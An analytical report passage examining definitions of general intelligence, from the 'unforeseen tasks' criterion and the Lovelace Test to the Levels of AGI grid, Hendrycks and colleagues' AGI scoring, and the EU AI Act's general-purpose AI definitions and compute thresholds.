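The planner was also plainly narrow. Jónsson, Morris and colleagues explain in *Planning in Interplanetary Space* (2000) that it built its plans by consulting a model of this one spacecraft. One rule in the model was that the engine could thrust in a given direction only while the craft was pointing that way. Plans could contain more than a hundred tasks, and Jónsson and colleagues proved that the planner's method was complete, meaning that it will find a valid plan if one exists and it has enough time. The engineers could therefore be fairly confident of getting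 a correct plan without knowing what the plan would be. The planner might have surprised them every day for years and still been able only to plan for Deep Space 1.

In the planner example, the Jina AI writer conflates unforeseen results with unforeseen tasks. A brilliant move by a chess program may astonish its programmers, but they built it to play chess. The definition is about tasks, so the planner isn't a counterexample. It does show that an astonishing result need not come from a general system.

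Digital evolution provides many more surprises of this kind. A researcher starts with a population of simple programs or simulated creatures, scores each one, and makes altered copies of the best. After many rounds, the population may contain something that nobody would have thought of building. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects such cases, which its organisers gathered by asking for anecdotes on the field's mailing lists.

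Often the surprise was that evolution had produced something the researcher didn't want, for instance by exploiting a bug in the code or optimizing some uninteresting feature. Suppose a researcher wants simulated creatures to learn to walk and scores them by how far they travel. If an error in the simulated physics throws a creature across the room whenever it twitches, the creatures will evolve to be good at twitching. Nobody foresaw that they would travel this way, but they can't do anything else, not even walk.

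The collection also claims that digital evolution does not "blindly reflect the desires and biases" of its creators. That seems right, and it is a kind of independence from the designers, but a system can have it and still do only one thing. The anecdotes are also weak evidence of how often surprises happen, because people sent them in for being surprising.

None of this contradicts the basic definition, but it does rule out strengthening it to make the ability to do unforeseen tasks sufficient for general intelligence. Any narrow system that turned out to have one unplanned use would then count as generally intelligent.

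### What "envisioned" might mean

If "envisioned" has its ordinary meaning, the foresight objection succeeds. A defender's best hope is to argue that Agüera y Arcas and Norvig meant something else by the word.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig may have meant "specifically trained for". This fits their remark that engineers train a narrow system explicitly for each of its tasks. Team A didn't use its list in training, so on this reading A's model and B's model get the same verdict, regardless of which tasks anyone thought of. The condition also makes sense when applied to people. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compared good AI tests to exams that ask students questions they didn't meet while studying. The teacher who sets such an exam has thought of every question on it, but the questions only need to be new to the student.

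The difficulty is in the word "specifically". Suppose the training text for both models includes a folder of French sentences with English translations. Team A added the folder to teach its model to translate, while team B downloaded it by accident along with everything else. If "specifically" refers to the engineers' purpose, only A's model was specifically trained to translate, so the definition again treats two identical models differently, this time because of what the engineers intended.

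A defender can avoid this by considering only what is in the training data and ignoring why it is there. The definition then no longer depends on the engineers, which answers the foresight objection. But it becomes much harder to show that a language model can do tasks it wasn't trained for, because somebody would have to search the whole training text for anything resembling the task and decide how close a resemblance is too close. The condition would also still be about how the system was made, which Agüera y Arcas and Norvig objected to in other people's criteria.

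A defender might instead distinguish between foreseeing a class of tasks and foreseeing each task in it. An engineer can expect people to ask a model for anything they can describe, yet never have thought of equiantonyms. Without this distinction, a team that set out to build a machine that could do anything would count as having foreseen every task. The machine would then fail the definition even if it worked, so nobody could build a generally intelligent system on purpose.

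The engineers on Deep Space 1 had this kind of general foresight. They knew what sort of plans the planner would make, but generating every possible plan was "clearly impossible", as Nayak and colleagues put it. Late in the project they worked out 25 moments at which the shape of the plan would change and tested 88 cases around them. Their foresight about the class of plans also had gaps. In earlier tests they had assumed that the spacecraft would never need more than 20 minutes to turn, when some turns could take over an hour.

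Researchers disagree about a similar question for self-adaptive systems, which are programs that monitor their surroundings and reconfigure themselves when conditions change. In *Uncertainty in Self-Adaptive Systems*, Hezavehi, Weyns and colleagues (2021) asked 51 researchers whether such systems can deal only with changes that someone anticipated, and 15 agreed while 36 disagreed. One who agreed argued that any ability to adapt to new situations "must have been built into the system". That is probably true, but it doesn't mean that anyone anticipated the situations. One who disagreed suggested predicting "classes" of likely changes, which also means building something in beforehand, so some of the disagreement may be about the word "anticipated". The survey collected opinions and can't show what such systems can do.

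However, distinguishing a class of tasks from its members makes the definition very easy to satisfy. There are more than eight quadrillion ways to multiply one eight-digit number by another, and the designers of a pocket calculator considered almost none of them individually. If each multiplication is a separate task, the calculator does a huge number of tasks its designers didn't foresee. A defender could reply that multiplication is a single task, but would then need a rule for telling tasks apart. The distinction also helps only engineers who aimed for a broad class of tasks, and not team A, which wrote down all fifty of its tasks one by one.

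The best reply is probably to make the condition counterfactual, so that a task counts as unforeseen if the system would still have succeeded at it had none of its designers thought of it. Team A's model passes, because the team would have built the same model without the list. Sanghi and Dowe's program fails on Fibonacci sequences, because they would not have written a rule for those sequences without thinking of them. It would have passed on Joe's walk if it had somehow solved that puzzle. All three results seem right.

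The condition is hard to state precisely. If it means that the finished system would still have succeeded whatever its designers had been thinking, then every system passes, including Sanghi and Dowe's program, which would still continue a Fibonacci sequence. So a defender has to imagine the whole process of building the system going differently, and this produces some wrong answers. Suppose that thinking about translation leads engineers to invent a general method of learning from text. Their model would not exist without that thought, so it fails the condition for translation, even though nobody built in anything specific to translation. Team B's model passes for translation because the folder of French sentences would have been there anyway, yet that folder may contain the very sentences that the examiner asks the model to translate.

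Agüera y Arcas and Norvig could not comfortably adopt this version either, because no test of a finished model can establish what its designers would have built if they had never had a certain thought. The two writers could have avoided the problem by leaving designers out. They wanted to explain why a model trained on several tasks together is still narrow, and they could have said that it fails at tasks outside that set. An examiner can check this by giving the model some of those tasks.

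## Earlier definitions that rest on someone's surprise

The British mathematician Alan Turing connected a machine's intelligence with people's expectations of it before Agüera y Arcas and Norvig did. In his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, he argued that whether people regard something as intelligent depends as much on their own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. He thought people who can explain and predict an object's behaviour feel little temptation to call it intelligent. One person might therefore consider an object intelligent while another, who had found out the rules of its behaviour, did not.

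Turing's two men resemble the two teams of engineers, except that the men look at one machine instead of building two. But Turing was describing when people feel inclined to call something intelligent, under a heading that called intelligence "an emotional concept". He didn't claim that the better-informed man was right, or that an object becomes less intelligent when somebody works out its rules.

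### Turing's answer to Lady Lovelace

In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer. She wrote that it had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Alan Turing took up her remark in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), which introduced the Turing test. One version of Lovelace's point is that a machine can never take anyone by surprise. Turing replied that machines surprised him often, mostly because he had calculated too little or too hastily to know what to expect.

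This is a good answer to the claim that machines never surprise people. It also attributes the surprise to Turing rather than to the machine, since a more patient Turing would have predicted what the same machine did. Admitting this did not weaken his argument, because he was only rebutting an objection and never offered surprise as a mark of intelligence.

He also asked whether people ever do anything "really new" themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* develops this reply with the example of a deterministic universe, where the laws of nature and the starting conditions fix everything that happens. In one sense nothing new ever happens there, but its inhabitants could still be surprised all the time.

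### Withdrawing the word

In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), Marvin Minsky wrote that "intelligence" seemed to him to mean little more than performances that people respect but do not understand. He compared it to depth in mathematics, because a theorem tends to look trivial once someone really understands the proof.

Minsky's remark is best read as an observation about how people use the word "intelligence." If it were a definition, chess players would stop being intelligent once psychologists worked out how people play chess. Minsky evidently didn't want that. He expected people as well as machines to seem less mysterious once someone understood how they worked, and he warned against concluding that computers cannot think.

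Chollet quotes Reed's remark that a machine's feat stops looking intelligent once people know how the machine does it, whereas they would think Reed very bright if he beat the world chess champion. Complaints about receding goalposts are largely about this habit. Chollet thinks people who complain of this "AI effect" confuse the process of intelligence, which the researchers went through, with the program it produced.

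On this account, critics who change their minds after reading a program's code are correcting a mistake about where its skill came from. Reading the code could also raise their opinion of the program, if it showed that the program had taught itself to play well from a handful of games. Someone who calls a program intelligent only when nobody understands it would have to withdraw the word even then. Chollet gives the better reason for changing one's mind, but he doesn't establish that it was the critics' actual reason. Some of them may simply have lost interest once they knew how the program worked.

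### The Lovelace Test

Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci made the designer's ignorance an explicit condition in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (2001). Selmer Bringsjord, a philosopher, also proposed with Schimanski that AI be defined by intelligence tests. David Ferrucci later developed Watson, the IBM computer that won at *Jeopardy!*, according to Vice. The three thought that the Turing test encourages trickery, because people who build programs to pass it know they are only trying to fool the judges. Bringsjord's worry, as described in Mind Matters' *Thinking Machines?* (2020), is that a machine that sounds human may reveal only its creators' cunning.

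They had no patience with Turing's answer to Lovelace, which they called "mysterious" at best and "incompetent" at worst. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports their argument, computers do things people didn't intend because the people weren't clever or careful enough, or because the hardware failed, and none of this amounts to originating anything. They therefore asked for more than surprise. Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, sets out their conditions. A machine passes if and only if:

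- it produces some output, such as a story;
- the output comes from processes the machine can repeat, and not from a fluke hardware error;
- the designer, or someone with the designer's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how the machine produced it.

The last condition differs from the one in *Noema*. An engineer may easily explain how a model wrote a poem that the engineer never imagined anyone would request, or may expect a task for years and still not know how the finished system does it.

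But the verdict still depends on what the designer understands. Suppose a programmer builds a story-writing program using a component that somebody else wrote and that she doesn't understand. The program writes a story with a clever twist, and she can't explain where the twist came from, so the program passes. She then reads the component's manual and traces the twist step by step. The program now fails, although it hasn't changed.

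A defender could reply that the manual was among the designer's resources, so the program never passed. Then it matters how much time and study the test allows her. Riedl reports the criticism that anyone with the resources to build the machine could also explain its output, given enough time, which would make the test unbeatable. He adds that this also applies to machines that learn, because someone can deduce what data the output required. So a one-week limit would make the result depend on how much the designer can learn in a week, while with no limit every machine would fail and the test couldn't distinguish a chess program from a mind.

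The encyclopedia entry gives a simpler answer to Bringsjord and his colleagues. It argues that people originate something, in the relevant sense, almost every time they talk, because they produce new sentences that suit the circumstances. The entry left open whether a computer could do this. Language models now plainly can, and anyone can check this without consulting their designers.

Riedl's own replacement takes the designer out. A human evaluator asks the machine for a certain type of thing and lists constraints it must meet, for example a story in which aliens abduct a boy and a girl saves the world with the help of a talking cat. A referee can veto requests that would be unrealistic for an average person. Each evaluator starts with one constraint and adds another in every round until the machine fails, and the machine's score is the average length of these runs. (Strictly, Riedl's formula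 also counts the round in which it fails.)

Surprise plays only a minor part in Riedl's test. An evaluator who chooses constraints in the hope of defeating the machine will probably be surprised when it succeeds, but that surprise doesn't affect the score. Two identical machines given the same requests can expect the same score whatever their builders knew. The drawback is that Riedl gives only a way to compare machines, with no threshold at which one counts as intelligent.

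### Emergence

Researchers in artificial life, who build simulated creatures and lifelike robots, ran into the same difficulty with the word "emergence". They use it for behaviour of a whole system that arises from simple interactions between its parts and that nobody wrote into the rules. In *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère complained that colleagues used the label too freely. A programmer who sees a bank's accounting program do something odd looks for the bug, but researchers who see the same in a society of simulated agents may call it emergent behaviour and investigate no further.

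In 1999 they proposed a test, modelled on Turing's, with three conditions:

- Design: the designer builds the system by describing local interactions between its components in one language.
- Observation: an observer who fully understands the design describes the behaviour of the whole system in another language.
- Surprise: the causal link between the two descriptions is not obvious to the observer, who therefore feels surprise.

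The observer and the designer can be the same person. One of their examples is Langton's ant, which walks on a grid of black and white squares. It paints each white square it lands on black and turns right, and it paints each black square white and turns left. After thousands of moves, the ant starts to build a "highway", a repeating pattern that extends indefinitely in one direction. They diagnosed emergence because knowing the rules doesn't prepare anyone for the highway.

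In 1987, Craig Reynolds gave each bird in a simulated flock three rules: avoid crowding your neighbours, steer in their average direction, and move towards their average position. The flock would part around an obstacle and rejoin on the other side, and people considered this a clear case of emergence. But Ronald and colleagues thought that one could now deny it, even though the birds still follow the same rules, because computer graphics had made such flocks so common that they no longer surprised anybody. Ronald and colleagues accepted this awkward consequence and wrote that the diagnosis depends on "the sophistication of the observer."

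They knew that people are easily surprised, "as any novice magician will attest", so they cared less about the initial surprise than about how hard it is to overcome by connecting the rules with the behaviour. That is an improvement, but the bird example doesn't quite fit it, because watching a lot of films with digital flocks makes flocking familiar without making it any easier to deduce from three rules.

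Luc Steels proposed a criterion for emergence that doesn't depend on anyone's surprise. He built a robot with two behaviours, avoiding obstacles and seeking walls, that together made it follow walls. Steels called the wall-following emergent because describing it requires a new category, equal distance from the wall, which the robot neither senses nor uses to control itself. Ronald and colleagues agreed with him on how the robot worked but refused to call the wall-following emergent, since anyone who knew about the two behaviours could easily predict it. By Steels's criterion, it remains emergent even after people get used to it.

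Half a century earlier, the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim had also treated emergence as relative, but to a theory rather than to anyone's surprise, in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948). Some writers had called the transparency of water emergent because no one could have predicted it from the properties of hydrogen and oxygen. Hempel and Oppenheim separated the psychological question of whether a feature is unexpected from whether a theory allows anyone to deduce it. They called a feature of a whole emergent relative to a theory if no one can use that theory to deduce the feature from a specified set of facts about the parts. They concluded that emergence reflects the state of knowledge at a given time rather than something inherent in the water, so a feature can stop being emergent when scientists have a better theory.

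As with the birds, the verdict changes while the water stays the same. But a claim that names its theory doesn't go out of date. If nobody can deduce the transparency of water from the chemistry of 1850, that will always be true of the chemistry of 1850. The answer also doesn't depend on whether a chemist finds the transparency surprising.

Sometimes a particular person's knowledge is what matters. Ronald and Sipper (2001), in *Surprise versus unsurprise*, imagine an engineer who builds a cart that delivers office mail by following painted lines. The cart should hold no surprises. The company's president then asks for a robot that picks up rubbish at night, which the engineer produces by digital evolution. The robot clears 72% of the rubbish it finds, and the engineer can't fully explain how. Ronald and Sipper call this "unsurprising surprise" because the engineer expected the robot to work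 but is still amazed whenever he thinks hard about it.

Ronald and Sipper suggest that a diagnosis of emergence should trigger a stringent review of how the company tests the product. This is sensible, because an engineer who doesn't understand a machine can't easily predict when it will go wrong. As engineers come to understand a process better, emergence subsides, in Ronald and Sipper's phrase, and there is less reason for the extra testing. The label depends on what the engineer knows, but that isn't a problem for this purpose.

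It would be a poor label for general intelligence, however, because the robot can surprise its makers and still do only one job, like the planner on Deep Space 1. Ronald and Sipper also diagnosed emergence in neural networks that recognise handwriting, because their designers can't fully explain how the networks handle unfamiliar characters so well. These networks would arguably meet the last condition of the Lovelace Test, judged by what their designers could explain at the time, yet they were as narrow as any program in this report.

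### Naming the observer

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) make the best case for definitions of this kind in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*. An open-ended system is, roughly, one that never runs out of interesting new things to produce. They define a system as open-ended for a given observer if the things it produces, which they call artefacts, are both novel and learnable for that observer.

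The observer sees the artefacts one at a time and tries to predict later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting artefact number T after seeing the first t, and let E stand for the average over chance. The two conditions are then:

- Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is some T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- Learnability: whenever t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

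Suppose the artefacts are aircraft designs, and a student who has seen ten of them would predict the twentieth with an average error of 3. Novelty requires that her average error be above 3 for some design after the twentieth, if she has still seen only those ten. Learnability requires that her average error on the twentieth fall below 3 once she has seen fifteen.

The learnability requirement excludes mere noise. A television that shows random static soon stops being novel, because the viewer learns that it is random and there is nothing more to learn. If someone keeps switching it to arbitrary new channels, it becomes novel again, but the old channels don't help the viewer predict the next one. This sequence would meet a definition that required only surprise, but it isn't learnable.

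Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that different observers will get different results. A mouse might find the aircraft designs novel but couldn't learn from them, and a superintelligent alien might understand them perfectly and find nothing new. They give a similar example using AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Expert players find its strategies surprising and can learn from them, but an average player at some point can no longer learn from it. An oracle that already knew the perfect strategy, and cared only how often AlphaZero would win against it, would never find the program's play novel.

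Large language models do not meet the definition for any observer who can model their training data, because such an observer eventually finds nothing new in a fixed body of text. They may look open-ended to people, since nobody can remember enough of the text. So even under this definition, a better-informed observer can reach a different verdict about the same systems that Agüera y Arcas and Norvig were writing about.

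Hughes and colleagues deny that this makes open-endedness a matter of opinion. Once someone fixes the observer, researchers can prove theorems and run experiments, for example by measuring how well people predict a system's next product. They also suggest that all reasonable observers might eventually agree, if being reasonable means approximating Solomonoff induction, a mathematical ideal of prediction. They leave that question open, and the rest of their defence doesn't depend on the answer. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) adopts their definition and also specifies what the observer has seen.

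They are right that this kind of relativity is harmless. It is a fact, for example, that chocolate is poisonous to dogs but not to people. The problem with the unforeseen-tasks definition is that it uses a different observer for each machine, namely whoever built it. If "poisonous" similarly meant "harmful to the cook", one of two identical walnut cakes could be poisonous and the other not, because only one of the cooks was allergic to walnuts. Stating clearly that the observer is the cook would not remove this difference.

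A defender could instead choose one panel of engineers, list the tasks they can foresee on a certain date, and use that list for every machine. The models built by the two teams would then get the same verdict, which answers the foresight objection. But somebody has to choose the panel, and one that foresaw fewer tasks would make every machine look more general. Hughes and colleagues usually choose human observers because they want systems whose discoveries people can understand and use. It is hard to find a comparable reason for choosing any particular panel when the question is how many kinds of task a machine can do.

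## Counting tasks, whatever the designers intended

General intelligence can also be defined as competence at a wide enough range of tasks, whether or not the designers foresaw those tasks or trained the system for them. The models that teams A and B built can do the same fifty tasks, so they get the same verdict under this definition, and team A's list doesn't affect it.

People already judge each other by what they can do, whatever anyone intended for them. A pianist whose parents planned her career may play no better than one whose parents wanted her to become a dentist. One drawback of this view is that a machine full of built-in answers counts for as much as one that works its answers out. The view also requires some way to measure a range of tasks, which is the harder problem.

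### Performance and generality

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) put the view into a usable form in *Position*, better known as "Levels of AGI". One of the eight writers was Shane Legg, and Marcus and Davis had taken his diplomatic answer about the *Noema* essay as agreement. The eight accepted that generality is crucial but thought it had to come with a measure of performance, since a model that writes code or does mathematics unreliably isn't yet good enough. They therefore rate each system on both generality and performance.

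Performance is how well a system does a task compared with adults who have the relevant skill. A machine's written English, for instance, competes only with that of people who are literate and fluent. Generality is the range of tasks at which the system reaches a given standard. The two ratings make a grid, which Morris and colleagues filled in with examples in 2023:

| Level | Standard | Narrow systems | General systems |
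|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, other simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | none yet |
| 3. Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none yet |
| 4. Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none yet |
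| 5. Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | none yet |

(There is also a level zero for things that aren't AI. Calculators are in its narrow column, and its general column contains Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people do small jobs for pay.)

In this scheme, a narrow system does a clearly defined task or set of tasks. A general one does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills, and its level depends on how well it does most of them. The language models of 2023 could write short essays about as well as a competent adult, but they were at the lowest level for most other tasks, so Morris and colleagues classified them as "Emerging AGI". They put the *Noema* definition at the same level. A system that matched the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks would be a "Competent AGI".

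Morris and colleagues remark in passing that people usually associate AGI with capabilities "not explicitly anticipated by the developer". But none of their six principles for a good definition mentions the developer's expectations, and the grid doesn't include them. Their first principle is to define AGI by capabilities, not processes. By processes they meant things like understanding and consciousness, not the origin of a capability. Still, if a definition ignores how a machine works, there is little reason for it to include what the engineers expected.

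This scheme depends heavily on what "most" means, which Morris and colleagues admitted they had not settled. They left open which tasks belong in the set, what share of them a system must do, and whether some tasks should be compulsory. They expected the share to be very high but below 100%, because people's abilities are uneven too. They thought nobody could list everything a general intelligence can do, so they wanted a "living benchmark" with an agreed procedure for adding tasks, but they didn't propose one.

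### Ten abilities at ten per cent each

Two years later, 33 researchers did write a list. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The group included Gary Marcus and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which sorts human mental abilities into groups based on test results. The researchers used this theory to choose ten broad abilities, divided each into narrower ones, and adapted tests that psychologists give to people.

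Each broad ability is worth up to 10 points, and a system with all 100 is an AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues scored two OpenAI models:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
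| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Many of the sample questions would be easy for a person. One asks whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme, and another asks the system to draw as many circles as it can with a mouse in 20 seconds. Storage, for which neither model earned a point, means keeping new information from recent experience, such as the gist of a story. Retrieval includes recalling facts without making them up.

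Hendrycks and colleagues described the tasks and gave examples, rather than supplying a fixed set of questions with an automatic score. They expected people to grade systems themselves using the best tests available at the time. This should make the definition last longer than an ordinary benchmark, but two honest graders can reach different totals. In August 2026 the project's website still listed the scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5, although OpenAI had long since replaced both models.

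The total can also mislead, as Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. A system could score 90 with a zero for long-term memory storage, which would leave it with a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing all ten scores, not just the total. They also warn against "capability contortions", in which a strength hides a weakness. For example, a programmer can paste an entire codebase into the prompt every morning to make up for the model not remembering it from the day before.

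As with the grid, the designers' expectations don't affect the score. If OpenAI had predicted GPT-5's result for every ability, the model would still have 57 points.

### How European law dropped the clause

Companies need to know whether a law applies to them, so a legal definition can't be even slightly vague, as a philosophical one can. The European Union's AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021, mostly regulates AI systems by their intended purpose. A program that sorts job applications faces stricter rules than one that sorts holiday photographs. Because a language model has no single purpose, lawmakers had to create a category for it.

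Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin (2023) collected the early attempts in *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems*. In December 2022 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, proposed to cover any system that its provider (roughly, the company that develops it and puts it on the market) intended to perform "generally applicable functions" such as speech recognition or translation. Uuk and colleagues thought this might include even linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. In a survey they cite, 45% of European start-ups said their products were general purpose under the Council's wording, and another 13% weren't sure.

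In *A Proposal for a Definition of General Purpose Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2022), Gutierrez, Aguirre and colleagues had already suggested something closer to the *Noema* definition. Their general purpose system can do different tasks, including some that nobody "intentionally and specifically trained" it for. Mozilla's Gahntz and Pershan mentioned foresight explicitly, referring to purposes "not foreseen or declared" by the original providers. The abstract of *General Purpose Artificial Intelligence Systems (GPAIS)* (2023) similarly describes AI that solves many tasks "without being specifically designed for them".

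In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted its own definition of a general purpose AI system: one that people can use in, and adapt to, a wide range of applications for which it was "not intentionally and specifically designed". The definition was part of a long set of amendments, which passed by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions, according to the summary in the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

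Parliament's wording resembles that of Gutierrez and colleagues, but the differences would have mattered in court. Under their proposal, a system qualifies if it can do even *some* tasks for which nobody specifically trained it, whereas Parliament required a *wide range* of such applications. Parliament also wrote "designed" rather than "trained", and a developer can more easily claim afterwards to have designed a system for a task than to have trained it for that task.

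Imagine a company that doesn't want its chatbot to count as general purpose. Its lawyers produce a document, dated before training began, that lists nine thousand applications, from writing wedding speeches to debugging spreadsheets. The company had put a few examples of each into the training text. The lawyers argue that the company therefore designed the chatbot intentionally and specifically for all nine thousand. Customers may have found a few other uses, they say, but not a wide range, so the chatbot isn't general purpose. By the same reasoning, a competitor's identical chatbot is general purpose, because its training text contained the same examples by accident.

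This is the foresight objection with legal consequences. It might well have failed in practice, because a judge could have decided that a few examples don't amount to specific design, or that any chatbot with nine thousand planned uses must have a wide range of unplanned ones. Success could also have harmed the company. Claiming to have designed a chatbot specifically for choosing between job applicants gives regulators a reason to apply the stricter rules for that purpose.

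The company would not have gained much, either. According to a document from the Council of the European Union, the European Parliament placed its new requirements on foundation models, the large models on which companies build AI systems, whereas the Council had placed its requirements on general purpose systems. In the amendment just before the one about general purpose systems, Parliament defined a foundation model partly as one "designed for generality of output". A company that claimed to have planned for everything would therefore have come close to admitting that it had made a foundation model.

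The two definitions therefore treated intention in opposite ways. Intending a system to be general could help move it from the first category to the second. If a company's model became general by accident, that could help place it in the first category and keep it out of the second, which could be a problem or an opportunity for the company.

The final Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, avoids these problems. Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, however the provider puts it on the market. "Competently" sets a standard of performance and "wide range" a standard of generality, much as in the grid. The article mentions training on large amounts of data only as an example. The nine thousand applications no longer help the company, because each is now evidence that its model is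 general purpose.

The new wording addresses the foresight objection, because identical models now have the same status. The drafters may have had quite different reasons for the change, which also shifted the focus from systems to the models inside them.

### Using computation as a proxy

Companies still needed to know how many tasks count as a wide range. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) mostly use training compute and type of output instead of a count. Under the guidelines, a model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. FLOP are floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications that a computer performs. The law firm Freshfields explains in *EU AI Act unpacked #27* that the guidelines aren't binding but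 that the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

Training computation is much easier to check than breadth. According to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, the research organisation Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models that met the threshold, and 126 more that might have. This threshold is separate from the higher one of 10²⁵ FLOP, above which the Act presumes that a general-purpose model also presents systemic risks (PPC Land, 2025).

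The European Commission clearly did not equate computation with generality. Its *General FAQ* allows that a model above the threshold may lack significant generality and that one below it may have enough. A very large model that could only transcribe speech would presumably exceed the threshold but lack significant generality.

Computation, like intention, is also a fact about how someone made a model. Two teams could produce identical models with different amounts of computation if one of them wrote wasteful code, and only one of the models might then exceed the threshold. This would be a serious fault in a definition, but it is tolerable in a rule of thumb because the final judgment still depends on what the model can do.

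The Commission raised the compute threshold in its rule of thumb between the draft and the final version. *EU Commission* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, compares the two versions and gives the earlier threshold as 10²² FLOP. A text-generating model trained with 5 × 10²² FLOP was therefore presumptively general-purpose under the draft but fell below the final threshold, although its abilities had not changed.

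### One task or thousands

The Act's definition refers to "distinct tasks", so anyone applying it has to decide when two tasks are distinct. Language models make this difficult. The Jina AI writer counted next-word prediction as one task, while Agüera y Arcas and Manyika counted it as none. A user would probably say the model does thousands, including answering letters, fixing code and explaining the offside rule.

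The person who says "one" isn't wrong, but is describing the model's work very generally. People can write almost any question as a text for the model to continue, so a system that continued every text well could answer almost anything. By this standard a human also does only one task, moving the right muscles at the right time, so a count of one isn't evidence that a person or a model is narrow.

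Any list of tasks can be merged into one. Suppose an examiner tests a system on translating paragraphs, playing chess and diagnosing infections. She can define a single new task in which she announces "translation", "chess" or "diagnosis", sets a problem of that kind, and averages the scores. This counts as a task because a task only has to be a kind of problem with a way of scoring the answers. The same system can therefore be counted as doing three tasks or one. She could combine team A's fifty tasks in the same way, or all the work in the world.

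Splitting one task into many is just as easy. Translation divides by language, subject and sentence length, and addition divides into adding one, adding two and so on without end, as the pocket calculator's multiplications do.

Percentages don't solve the problem. Suppose that a system can translate but can't play chess or diagnose infections, so that it passes one task in three. If the examiner divides translation into 98 language pairs, and the system can manage all of them, it passes 98 tasks out of 100. In general, if a system passes *k* tasks out of *n*, and someone splits one of the passed tasks into *m* parts that the system also passes, its share becomes

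(*k* + *m* − 1) / (*n* + *m* − 1),

which gets as close to 100% as anyone likes as *m* grows. Splitting a failed task into *m* failed parts instead gives *k* / (*n* + *m* − 1), which shrinks towards zero. A requirement to do "most cognitive tasks" therefore means nothing until someone has decided how to tell tasks apart.

This objection is serious, but it doesn't make every comparison of breadth meaningless. Suppose one system can solve every problem that another can, and some more. However the examiner divides those problems into tasks, the first system will pass at least as many as the second. Counting becomes arbitrary only when each system can do things the other can't, as with a chess program and a translator.

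The scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5 illustrate both points. GPT-5 did at least as well on each of the ten abilities, so its total is at least as high as GPT-4's however the abilities are weighted. But that total could be anything from zero, if only long-term memory storage counted, to 100%, if only mathematics did.

### Dividing tasks by occupation

If tasks don't come with boundaries, perhaps people can take some from the labour market. Governments already keep lists of what workers do, and they didn't write those lists to make any AI system look good or bad. OpenAI also defines AGI in terms of work, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) includes this in its collection of definitions.

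Uuk and colleagues considered several such lists for the EU. The American occupational database O\*NET has a catalogue of about 19,500 tasks and a shorter one of about 300 broader work activities. The longer catalogue lists recommending economic policies and advising on economic policies as separate tasks, so a system that could do both would get two points for what looks like one skill. The shorter catalogue might avoid this, but there is no way to tell from the database which of the two is correct. BIG-bench, a collection of tests for language models, has 213 tasks, including identifying legal moves in chess.

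Uuk and colleagues recognised the difficulty and recommended tasks that overlap as little as possible and are abstract enough to be meaningful but not too abstract to apply. This is reasonable advice to a committee, but it doesn't provide a rule for telling tasks apart, because the committee would already have to know which tasks overlap.

OpenAI's formula, perhaps unintentionally, contains a better idea, which is to measure work by its value instead of counting tasks. If an employer splits one job worth £40,000 a year into two worth £20,000 each, the number of jobs doubles but their total value stays the same. Splitting or merging jobs therefore doesn't change the share of valuable work that a machine can do. Any weight whose total stays the same when tasks are split or merged would also work, including hours worked or, as some researchers propose, a weight based on how simple or difficult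 each task is.

Tasks can be added up by their economic value, but the total doesn't measure breadth. A machine that could only trade bonds might produce more economic value than one that could cook, clean and look after children. Morris and colleagues point out that some tasks associated with intelligence, such as artistic creation, may have no well-defined price. The extreme case is the agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, reported in 2024, that OpenAI will have achieved AGI only when it has systems that can generate at least $100 billion in profits. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent.

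Weighting tasks by hours worked would be fairer to cleaners, but those hours change with the economy. When a country closes its mines, a machine that can dig coal scores as slightly less general there. This is harmless if the examiner uses figures from one named country and year for every machine. But the score then measures how much of that country's work a machine could do, which is perhaps more useful to an employment minister than to a computer scientist.

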